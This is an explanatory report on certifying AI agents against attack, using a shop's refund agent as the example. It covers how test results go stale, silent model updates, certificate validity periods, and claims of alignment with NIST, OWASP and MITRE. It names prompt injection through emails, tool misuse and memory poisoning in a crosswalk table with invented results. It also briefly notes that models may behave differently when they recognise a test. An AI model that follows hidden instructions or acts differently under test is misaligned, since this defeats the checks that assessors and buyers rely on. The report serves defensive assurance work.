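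A new data source changes the threat model. If the testers sent their attacks only in customers' emails, they learned little about how the agent responds to instructions hidden in a courier's delivery note, which it may trust more than an email.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its July submission to the Financial Stability Board, defines the system under assessment broadly enough to include all of these. Besides the prompts, tools and limits, the system may include memory, other agents to which it delegates work, monitoring, recovery mechanisms, and the production environment with its outside suppliers. The table also shows why AIUC considers testing the foundation model alone insufficient, since the model is the same in every row.

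Even with an identical set-up, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The evaluated configuration in IT security

Certifiers of IT security have dealt with this problem for decades under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems, firewalls and office printers. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body issues the certificate. The standard wording limits each certificate to "the specific version and release of the product in its evaluated configuration" and disclaims any endorsement of the product.

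The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* explains that a certification report and a "Security Target" must accompany the certificate. The Security Target describes the security properties that the laboratory evaluated. For the refund agent, the equivalent document would name the model version, the instructions, every tool and the refund limit, so that the shop could compare them with its own settings.

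A document that states a certificate's assumptions helps only if buyers read them. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 at level EAL4, which was high for a commercial operating system. The level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how strong an attacker it can resist. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the requirements assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users and covered only careless or casual attempts to break in. Shapiro concluded that the certificate didn't apply to a computer that was connected to the internet or ran email.

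Most businesses did both, so the certificate was accurate but largely irrelevant to how they used Windows. An assessor could make the same mistake with the refund agent by assuming that all emails come from honest customers. The agent might then pass easily, and the assumption might appear only on page 40 of a document that the supplier sends on request.

### How a true result becomes false

A result that was true in March can become false because the system has changed, people use it differently, or attackers have learned something new.

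The most obvious reason a result may stop holding is a change to the system, such as a new tool or a new model. The way the system is used can also change while the software stays the same. The shop might start selling furniture as well as lamps, so that more refunds reach the limit, or open the agent to business customers who ask for forty refunds at a time. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the same tool for all its vacancies, so the tool ranks applicants for whom nobody assessed it.

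New attacks can also make a result false while the system and its use stay the same, as CAISI's did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Suppose the shop keeps its orders in version 17.9 of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. On 14 May 2026, PostgreSQL (2026) announced fixes for 11 security vulnerabilities. Ten of them affect version 17.9, and four of those ten have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A laboratory could have correctly reported in April that 17.9 had no known flaws, and its finding would have been out of date in May although 17.9 hadn't changed. The next version, 17.10, was replaced on 13 August by 17.11, for which PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) list further security fixes.

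### Models that change without notice

The supplier knows when it changes its own instructions, but it may not know when the rented model changes. Companies that rent out models usually offer fixed versions, and customers assume a fixed version stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent only the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. The endpoint also returned the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely replies.

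These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because requests from other customers share the same hardware. The researchers therefore averaged them over several requests and compared the averages from two periods. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they pooled the measurements from both periods, split them at random many times, and counted how often a split gave a difference at least as large. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

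They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the 189 endpoints. Across six of the providers, the rate ranged from 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks, although some of the rates are based on only one or two changes. If changes arrive independently at a constant rate r per year, the chance that an endpoint goes t years without one is e^(−rt). At Chutes's rate, that chance would be about 82 per cent over three months, 45 per cent over a year and 4 per cent over four years. At Fireworks's rate, it would be about 58 per cent over three months and 11 per cent over a year.

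These figures don't show how often a certificate would become false. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or a different graphics card, and some of those changes may have had no effect on resistance to attack. The sample is also unusual, because only endpoints that return probabilities qualify. Such endpoints made up 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models.

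*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't need the probabilities. It looks for inputs on which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model gives the same first token every time for most inputs, but on these it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and stop the alternation. The researchers found such inputs on most of the 131 endpoints they tested.

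The same paper describes two cases from 2025 in which changes did affect users. On three occasions, rogue employees or bad updates altered the chatbot Grok's instructions, and the altered versions reached users. At Anthropic, infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A contract requiring Anthropic to announce changes wouldn't have helped during those weeks, because the company didn't yet know about the faults.

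*You've Changed* (2025), another paper on detecting silent updates, says that ideally there would be none. Until then, the refund agent's supplier can monitor the model for very little money. An alarm wouldn't show the cause or whether the agent had become easier to fool, but the supplier would know when to repeat the attack tests.

### How long certificates last

Certification schemes allow very different periods.

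| Certificate | Period of validity |
|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |
| Common Criteria, a US example | 2 years (August 2021 to August 2023) |
| Common Criteria, an Australian example | 5 years (March 2025 to March 2030) |
| EU AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | Up to 4 years |
| EU AI Act, products covered by Annex I | Up to 5 years |

The website sec-certs, which collects data on Common Criteria certificates, lists the American certificate as covering a VMware security program and the Australian one as covering network software from HPE Aruba. It also lists a Japanese certificate for a Canon security kit, with dates from 2005 to 2013. At PostgreSQL's recent pace of about one security release a quarter, about twenty would come out during the term of a five-year certificate for one version.

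The AI Act's periods come from *Article 44*, as published online by the European Commission. They apply to certificates from "notified bodies", the outside assessors that EU countries authorise under the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The refund agent probably falls under neither annex, so the Act is useful here mainly as a comparison.

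Each certificate states its own period of validity, up to a maximum of four or five years. A provider can ask for extensions, each up to the same maximum, but every extension requires a new assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed much of the Act in July 2026, left Article 44 as it was but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the amendment didn't postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 44, which limits how long certificates last, is therefore in force before the requirements that the certificates cover. A four-year certificate issued on the day the Annex III requirements begin to apply could run until December 2031.

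Perhaps few systems will need a four-year certificate, because the only Annex III systems for which an assessor can seek authorisation under the amendment are biometric ones, such as those that identify people remotely or infer their emotions.

A certificate can also end early. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, Article 44 obliges it to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the notified body sets. Until that deadline, the provider can presumably go on showing a valid certificate for a system that the notified body knows to be faulty. The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal. For an agent like the shop's, a restriction could be the most useful measure, because the certificate could exclude the refund tool but still cover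 answers to questions.

A certificate's validity can also depend on its issuer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, the law firm's copy of another provision, sets out one way certificates can stay provisionally valid after the notified body that issued them loses its authorisation. A national authority must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take responsibility for them immediately and finish its own assessment within 12 months. The provisional validity can be extended by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

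### Expiry dates and reassessment triggers

A fixed validity period is easy to understand and quick for a buyer to check, but its length has little to do with when a result stops being true. If the AI developer replaces the refund agent's model the day after the test, a 12-month certificate may already be wrong with 364 days left.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". In their plan, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, at regular intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to continuously monitor a system's behaviour and settings. For the refund agent, the assumptions could be the model version,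 the list of tools and the €200 limit.

AIUC gives a longer list of changes that should prompt a new look at a system. Several are technical, such as a new model, different safety settings, an extra data source or a higher transaction limit. Others concern use, such as a new group of customers or a larger scale. The list also includes changes in the threat environment, incidents and near misses, so it covers all three ways a result can become false.

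The AI Act's trigger is narrower. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if only the current user keeps using it. CERRE explains this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

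A new attack doesn't modify the system, so it can't trigger this rule. The provider can still lose its certificate under Article 44 if the attack leads the notified body to find that the system no longer meets the requirements, but somebody first has to tell the notified body about the attack.

The words "foresee or plan" also give providers some discretion. In another of CERRE's examples, the supplier of the recruitment tool replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which changes the tool's accuracy considerably. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on the changes anticipated in the original assessment, so providers have a reason to define that assessment broadly. A broad definition is sensible if the assessor tested the range of changes it allows. If the refund agent's supplier merely wrote "future model updates" into its plan, nobody would have tested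 the models that the phrase covers.

CERRE suggests guidance with examples of changes that do and don't count, as regulators already provide for medical software. It also cites the European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The draft's test is whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The tool that changes the card on an order would clearly qualify. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting probably wouldn't, although even small wording changes can affect language models in surprising ways.

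Triggers can also discourage useful changes. If a certificate covers only PostgreSQL 17.9, a company that installs the May fixes has a safer database but no longer runs the certified version. Similarly, under the amended AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would be safer.

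Common Criteria schemes have ways to reduce this problem. The Swedish scheme, run by the defence procurement agency FMV, offers "assurance continuity", meaning re-evaluation or certificate maintenance for products it has already certified. Canada has gone further and now monitors products after certification and follows up on patches, according to ICCC's *Little Brother Is Watching* (2026), the summary of a conference talk. The summary describes certifications as "a snapshot in time" and attributes the new process to the pace of technical change.

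Triggers only work if somebody notices the event. Anthropic's faults in 2025 would have triggered a review under AIUC's list, but for weeks nobody knew about them. An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed change can go without review. A certificate for the refund agent should therefore have both an expiry date and a list of triggers.

### Whether constant retesting costs too much

One objection to retesting every release is the cost. Suppose a full round of attack tests on the refund agent costs €5,000. A supplier with weekly releases would pay €260,000 a year, and a small supplier might release fewer improvements or give up the certificate. If the tests took a week, the next release would also be out by the time they finished.

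AIUC considers a targeted reassessment after a change generally better than a full one, as long as the supplier can show which parts the change doesn't affect. EU product law is similar. CERRE notes that the Commission's guide to product rules (the "Blue Guide") doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect, even if the modification is substantial.

How much the supplier must retest when the AI developer replaces the model depends on how the supplier built the agent. If the payment service enforces the €200 limit, the tests of that limit remain valid, because the testers already assumed that an attacker controls the model. Only the tests of the model's behaviour need repeating. If the limit is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, a new model may treat that sentence differently, and the supplier has to test everything again. A control that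 doesn't depend on the model is safer, and it also costs less to keep certified.

The difficulty is showing that the rest is unaffected. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The others use its estimate, directly or indirectly, to advise on anaesthetic doses, set the thresholds for alarms on the ward and help allocate beds. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The change follows a plan declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the same score may now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

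A retest limited to the first system would show an improvement and miss the damage. The same problem arises with the two payment tools, since a tester who examined only the new card tool would find that it moves no money. A targeted retest needs to cover the changed part and everything that uses its output. If the supplier can't trace what uses that output, it should run the full set of tests.

Software can do some of the repeated testing by rerunning a fixed list of old attacks after every release, perhaps overnight, to check whether the agent has become worse at resisting them. Adaptive tests take more work and are still necessary, but the supplier can save them for major changes and regular intervals.

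### What would show the right interval

A simple model shows which numbers a scheme would need to set those intervals. Let C be the cost of one round of tests, λ the average number of harmful changes per year, and L the yearly loss while such a change goes unnoticed. With T years between rounds, the tests cost C/T a year. A harmful change happens on average halfway between two rounds, so it goes unnoticed for about T/2 years and the expected loss is λLT/2 a year. The total is lowest when

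T = √(2C / (λL))

Suppose C is €5,000 and a harmful change happens once every two years, so λ is 0.5. If a fraudster could then take €2,000 a day (the shop's daily cap in the earlier example), L is €730,000 and the best interval is about 60 days. If a stricter cap limits the loss to €100 a day, the best interval is about 270 days. AIUC-1's three-month interval falls between the two.

The model is crude. A shop would probably notice a loss of €2,000 a day long before the next test, so regular tests matter more for harm that doesn't appear in the accounts, such as leaked addresses. But the model does show that λ is the missing number. The supplier knows what a test costs and the shop can estimate its losses, but neither can look up λ. The endpoint monitoring counted all the changes it could detect, and the harmful ones may be a small fraction of them.

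To measure λ, a scheme would need dated records of every change to many certified agents. It would have to run the same attacks before and after each change and record when attacks on an agent first succeeded more often than permitted. It would also have to record whether the cause was a change to the system, a change in its use or a new attack, because each calls for a different response.

AIUC is well placed to publish a first estimate of the failure rate, since it already repeats its tests every quarter. If one agent in ten that passed in one quarter failed in the next, the rate would be about 0.42 failures per agent per year. A buyer who wanted to be 95 per cent sure that a result still held would need a test from the last six weeks or so. If only one agent in a hundred failed, a test more than a year old would be enough.

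An average rate works less well for new attacks, because they can affect many agents at once. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger model succeeded in scenarios where weaker attackers had failed every time. When such a model is released, every certificate based on weaker attackers immediately becomes doubtful, even if it was issued a week earlier. A scheme should require reassessment when a much stronger model is released, even if the refund agent, its instructions and its customers have not changed.

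## What it means to cite NIST, OWASP, MITRE or ISO

The refund agent's supplier may print phrases such as "aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" or "tested against the OWASP Top 10" next to its badge. NIST and OWASP have probably never seen the agent. Whether the phrases help the shop depends on which document the supplier means and what the supplier did with it.

### What each document is for

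NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance with no pass mark. It groups outcomes and actions under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the refund agent, "Map" would include working out who loses money if the agent fails, and "Measure" would include testing it. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

NIST AI 100-2, a glossary of attacks on machine learning, has the narrower purpose of giving people who write other standards a common language for these attacks. The 2025 edition added an index for referring precisely to one attack or mitigation. Vassilev, who co-wrote it, suggests in a presentation that this will also help companies build products that check compliance.

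OWASP is a nonprofit foundation for software security. Its volunteers publish ranked lists of risks, with explanations and suggested mitigations. The latest Top 10 for applications built on language models came out on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Agents have had their own list since December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list and gave a real incident as an example for most entries.

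MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both sort attacks into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (how the attacker pursues them). ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been part of a real attack.

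Some ISO standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for management systems, set requirements that a certifier can audit against. NIST's framework, the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS weren't written to be audited against.

### A crosswalk for the refund agent

A certifier can use these lists to show what its tests cover. The testers label each test with the listed attack it tries, so readers can see which entries have no test. A crosswalk extends this by matching the entries of one list to those of another. AIUC-1, for example, maps to ATLAS and OWASP's agent list, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

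A small crosswalk for the refund agent might look like this, with invented test results.

| Attack | OWASP agent list, 2025 | OWASP language-model list, 2026 | Status | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an emailed invoice | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | 1, Prompt Injection | Tested | 500 adaptive attempts, 6 successes |
| Misuse of the payment tools | ASI02, Tool Misuse | 3, Excessive Agency | Tested in part | 40 attempts with the refund tool, no successes; none with the tool that changes the card |
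| False information planted in the agent's memory | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | 5, Data and Model Poisoning | Untested | Nothing |

The last row may be the most useful to the shop. If its agent remembers earlier conversations, the shop now knows to ask for a memory test or switch the memory off. The second row shows that the testers left out the card tool, which an attacker could use to send other customers' refunds to himself.

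Matching the entries takes judgement. OWASP's agent list has an entry for memory. The closest entry on its language-model list is probably data and model poisoning, although this attacker changes neither the model nor its training data. ATLAS has a better match, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory". A crosswalk should therefore show which list the testers worked from and treat the other columns as translations.

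Some entries won't apply. ASI07 concerns messages between agents, and the refund agent works alone. The testers should mark that entry "not applicable" and give the reason, because a blank could also mean they forgot it.

### What a label leaves out

If the supplier published only the labels, the first row would look the same whether 6 attempts had succeeded or 400, and even if the testers had sent only one email.

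A tester could send the agent ten attack emails, one for each entry on OWASP's agent list, and report full coverage. Even if all ten attacks failed, the test would rule out almost nothing. With one failed attempt per entry, the calculation used earlier for 5,000 failures puts the upper bound on each entry's success rate at 95 per cent.

Older security software provides good evidence on such labels. Endpoint detection products watch a company's computers for signs of an attack, and their makers label the detection rules with ATT&CK techniques. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared three commercial products and found that each covered between 48 and 55 per cent of the 191 techniques. Without the rules for low and medium risks, coverage fell to about 25 per cent. One product had 142 rules for a single technique, while roughly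 one technique in ten had only one rule, but both count equally towards coverage.

The researchers then examined 37 threats that at least two of the products had rules for. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a label, and the labels matched perfectly for only one. Two products had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. One maker labelled this as an attempt to control the computer and the other as an attempt to steal data, and both labels were reasonable.

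These were rules for detecting attacks on ordinary computers, so the percentages don't apply to tests of AI agents. But people who label attacks on an agent also have to choose between overlapping descriptions, so two reports may use the same label for different attacks or different labels for the same attack. The shop needs to see an example of each attack as well as its label.

Full coverage isn't always a sensible goal, either. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, and the researchers found that the known detection methods for 21 of those were ineffective. Adding rules for them anyway could have produced many false alarms. MITRE's own guidance warns users not to declare success when they have covered a technique. Still, a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage.

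### Lists that change

The same entry number can refer to different risks in different editions of a list. On OWASP's 2025 list for language models, number 6 was excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. In the 2026 edition, excessive agency is number 3, and number 6 is unbounded consumption, which includes attacks that run up the victim's computing bill. The security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the two editions. If a certificate lists "OWASP LLM item 6" without a year, the shop can't tell whether anyone tested the agent's permissions.

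The ranking is also based mainly on a community vote, so it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. According to Citadelo, incident data now make up 25 per cent of the weight. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped off the list on incident counts alone, which OWASP attributes to companies' efforts to defend against it. Expert opinion kept it in first place. A tester who chose attacks only by their frequency in past incidents might have left out prompt injection, the attack that matters most to the shop.

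MITRE often adds entries to ATLAS after new attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by May, ATLAS had moved to monthly updates, and a project with banks, security firms and other companies had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Monthly updates help defenders, but they mean that a claim of being "mapped to ATLAS" needs a version or a date.

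Even the latest version will have gaps. MITRE warns in its *Terms of Use* for ATT&CK that covering whole categories of techniques "will not guarantee full defensive coverage", because attackers may have undisclosed techniques or variations that it hasn't documented. The same reason applies equally to ATLAS.

### What the organisations say about their names

All four organisations restrict how companies may use their names.

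NIST's *Copyrights & Disclaimers* states that mentioning a commercial product on the NIST website "does not imply recommendation or endorsement by NIST". *Use of results or reports*, a federal regulation written for NIST's calibration and testing services, is broader: "NIST does not approve, recommend, or endorse any proprietary product or proprietary material." It also bars advertising that implies NIST's approval. Even when NIST has tested a device itself, the results apply only to that device at the time of the test.

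An older NIST guide gives the example of a company that builds an instrument from a NIST design and sells it as the "XYZ/NIST Instrument". NIST prohibits the name even if the advertising makes clear that NIST had no part in the venture. By the same reasoning, a supplier shouldn't call its product a "NIST refund agent", however closely it follows the framework.

OWASP's trademark guidelines forbid licensees from using its name in a way likely to "suggest or imply OWASP Foundation's endorsement of a specific company or its products". An older code of conduct for certifiers says OWASP "will not endorse any Certifying Body or their certification". A 2012 version of the code requires a visible disclaimer on any certification "based on OWASP materials". Others may sell assessments against OWASP's documents. LLMSVS's *Assessment and Certification*, an early draft of a security standard for language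 models, allows this "as long as they do not claim official OWASP certification".

OWASP's position has since become slightly less clear. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced the agent list alongside an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that would offer organisations "recognition, certification" and a chance to present their work. A supplier that mentions an OWASP certificate might mean something from this challenge, so the shop should ask who issued it and what the issuer examined.

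Companies may use MITRE ATT&CK free of charge, including in their products. But MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states, "The inclusion of MITRE ATT&CK does not imply endorsement or support from MITRE." Under MITRE Engenuity's *Terms of Use*, a company that runs MITRE's published product tests on itself must prominently disclose this. Nobody may claim to have "won" such an evaluation.

ISO "does not perform certification or issue certificates", and it doesn't let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. It asks people to take complaints about false claims to the certifier concerned first.

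### Five phrases a supplier may use

None of these rules stops a supplier from describing accurately what it did. The table shows what would make five common phrases true.

| Phrase | What has to be true | What the shop could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "Uses OWASP's agent list" | Somebody consulted the list for a particular purpose | The edition and the purpose, such as choosing attacks |
| "Mapped to MITRE ATLAS" | A crosswalk links the supplier's tests or controls to entries in ATLAS | The crosswalk, including the gaps |
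| "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" | The supplier compared its practices with the framework and they broadly match | The comparison, with the differences |
| "Conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" | The supplier meets all the requirements that apply to it | The audit report, or the evidence behind a self-declaration |
| "Certified by" a named certifier | That certifier issued a certificate for a stated object against stated criteria | The certificate, with its scope and dates |

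"Aligned with" causes the most trouble because it has no agreed threshold. A supplier that uses the phrase might have carried out nearly everything in NIST's framework or written one policy under each of the four functions. The shop can't tell which without the comparison.

The phrase "conforms to" makes sense only for a document that sets requirements. The OWASP Top 10 is a list of risks, so nobody can conform to it in the ordinary sense. The phrase also fits NIST's framework poorly, because organisations adapt the framework to their own needs, risk tolerance and resources.

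The claim "certified by ISO" is always false, and "certified by NIST" is false if the supplier means the AI RMF. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, states that NIST does not issue attestations against the framework or certify organisations or products. A private certifier can still write its own criteria based on NIST's guidance and issue certificates against them.

### The Luminos.AI certificate

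On 26 May 2026, Luminos.AI announced that it was the first company to earn the Applied AI Governance Certification from the Ethical Tech Project, a nonprofit led by people from the technology industry. Luminos.AI sells software for managing the legal risks of AI. The press release, *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified Under the Ethical Tech Project's Applied AI Governance Certification* (2026), describes the certification as "built on" NIST's framework and its checklist as "aligned to" the framework.

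Both phrases may well be accurate. Luminos.AI names ETP as the certifier and doesn't claim that NIST took part. It also acknowledges that NIST has no standard for evaluating companies that sell AI governance tools. It explains that ETP added criteria for these vendors, more detail on generative AI and agents, and a requirement that vendors can produce structured evidence for auditors. ETP's seven domains include risk mapping for particular uses, documentation, and the handling of risks over a system's life, which are sensible things for a buyer of governance software to ask about.

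The release goes further and calls the certificate "the AI RMF operationalized into an applied procurement assessment". ETP chose which parts of the framework to turn into criteria and what counts as meeting them. Another certifier could start from the same document, write a much easier checklist and cite NIST just as prominently. Luminos.AI's announcement doesn't explain how ETP checked the criteria, which version of the software it examined or how long the certificate lasts. A buyer would learn more from those details than from the connection to NIST.

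A certificate's meaning also depends on what was evaluated. ETP evaluated the ability of a vendor, Luminos.AI, to help customers govern AI. If the refund agent's supplier used Luminos.AI's software, the certificate would be some evidence that the supplier had chosen a capable tool, but it wouldn't show that the supplier used it well or that the agent resists attack.

According to the release, Luminos.AI's chief executive, Andrew Burt, co-authored the AI RMF. That is a good reason to think he understands the framework, but it doesn't show that NIST approves of his company's product. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework, and all of them could claim NIST's approval if contributing were enough.

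The same distinction applies to people who work for these bodies. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agent list. His review gives readers a reason to take the list seriously, but it doesn't make the list a NIST document. It has even less bearing on whether a particular agent passed a test based on it. Microsoft and CrowdStrike contributed to the project that expanded ATLAS, but helping to document an attack doesn't show that a company's own products withstand it. Sponsorship is an even weaker connection. When OWASP announced four new sponsors in September, it thanked them for supporting its research and community programmes, not for the security of their products.

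### BSI and AIUC-1

BSI is the United Kingdom's national standards body and also sells certification. Its customer page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, advertises standards, training, consulting, software, certification to ISO/IEC 42001, EU AI Act assessments of biometric systems, and certification to AIUC's scheme.

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 criteria, and BSI audits the operational controls against them. AIUC-1 is not a British Standard, though a buyer who sees BSI's name next to it might reasonably think it is. BSI describes its role plainly on its page about the scheme, but then invites customers to use "the AIUC Certification from BSI", although AIUC issues the certificate.

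BSI says one reason to choose it for AIUC-1 work is that three bodies have accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. This is relevant because auditors who can examine an AI management system have many of the skills needed to examine an agent's controls. But the three bodies assessed BSI's work on ISO/IEC 42001, not on AIUC-1.

Selling both standards and audits doesn't by itself make BSI's audits unreliable. BSI says it won't both advise a client on a management system or product and certify that client where there may be a conflict of interest. BSI's experience is a reason to trust that it checks a supplier's controls carefully, but it doesn't show whether AIUC chose the right criteria. A supplier could make the division of work clear by writing, "AIUC certified this agent against AIUC-1; BSI audited the operational controls."

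### When the law rewards following a framework

A supplier could object that this underrates the frameworks, because some laws attach consequences to following them. Citing a framework is more than marketing if a regulator must treat a company differently for following it.

The EU's AI Act gives legal effect to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Nolte and colleagues explain that once the Commission has accepted such a standard, Article 40 gives the provider of a high-risk system that follows it a presumption of conformity. The authorities then start by assuming that the system meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. A standard on record-keeping, for example, would create no presumption about cybersecurity. A standard also does not create a presumption of conformity just because ISO published it.

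Under Article 42, certificates and statements of conformity issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can similarly create a presumption that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they cover those requirements. If a certifier examined how a system protects stored data but not how it handles hostile inputs, the provider would still have to show by other means that it had dealt with hostile inputs.

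In December 2026 these presumptions have little effect for high-risk systems, because the postponed requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so its supplier couldn't use the presumptions even then.

According to Modulos, alignment with NIST's framework supports a defence under Texas's AI law, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Suppliers with customers in Texas therefore have a good legal reason to follow the framework, even though it is voluntary. Modulos also says that companies selling to regulated American buyers are expected to follow it as a baseline.

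To use such a defence, a company would need to show what it did, not just that it held a private certificate. The certificate might help as evidence, particularly if the certifier kept detailed records. NIST's revision of the framework also makes it important to record which version the company followed. A shop with customers in Texas could add a contract term requiring the refund agent's supplier to keep its comparison with the framework up to date and hand it over if the state opens a case.

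## Certificates issued by vendors or paid for by them

The refund agent's supplier has probably paid for every document that supports its product. It pays the certifier, the auditor and the testing firm, and it wrote some of the statements itself. These issuers don't all have the same reasons to be lenient, so the shop may not need to discount all their documents equally.

| Arrangement | Example | What a refusal would cost the issuer |
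|---|---|---|
| The vendor declares its own conformity | The supplier signs a statement that its agent met listed criteria | A document that helps it sell |
| The vendor awards itself a seal | The supplier puts a shield marked "AI Security Certified" on its website | The same, plus the appearance of outside approval |
| A seller of security tools certifies its customers | The maker of a prompt-injection filter gives a badge to every company that installs it | A customer, and the claim that its own filter works |
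| An independent certifier takes the vendor's money | An audit firm examines the agent for a fee | This year's fee and probably next year's |

### When a supplier speaks for itself

ISO/IEC 17050 is a standard for suppliers' declarations, and there is a good practical case for them. The supplier knows its agent better than any outside certifier does. It can sign a new declaration with every weekly release, which would be far too expensive with an outside certifier. If it declares that the payment service rejects refunds above €200 and this turns out to be false, the shop knows who made the false statement. The shop also knows from the start that the supplier has an interest in making the sale.

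A good declaration might fit on one page. The supplier could write that it sent 500 hostile emails to version 4.2 of the agent on 3 March, that the agent issued refunds it should have refused in response to two of them, and that the list of attack families is attached. The shop would learn more from that page than from many third-party certificates.

The declaration becomes misleading when readers can no longer tell whose judgement it is. If the supplier replaces the page with a shield and the word "certified", the tests behind it are the same, but most visitors will assume that an outsider checked them. Visitors will also no longer see the two successful attacks that the page reported.

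The filter maker that issues the badge is an outside company, but its filter is part of the system being examined, so it is judging its own work. To refuse the badge, it would have to tell a paying customer that the filter doesn't provide enough protection.

### What TRUSTe's seal showed about a website

In the early 2000s, well over a thousand websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an outside certifier that charged sites up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether the seal helped visitors tell good sites from bad ones.

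The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Roughly half a million popular sites were included, of which 924 had TRUSTe's seal. By these tests, 50 of the sites with the seal (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it.

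A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

This may be because complicated commercial sites are more likely to buy a seal and also have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore controlled for popularity and type of web address, and separately looked only at sites with forms or downloads. The negative association was weaker among those sites but didn't disappear.

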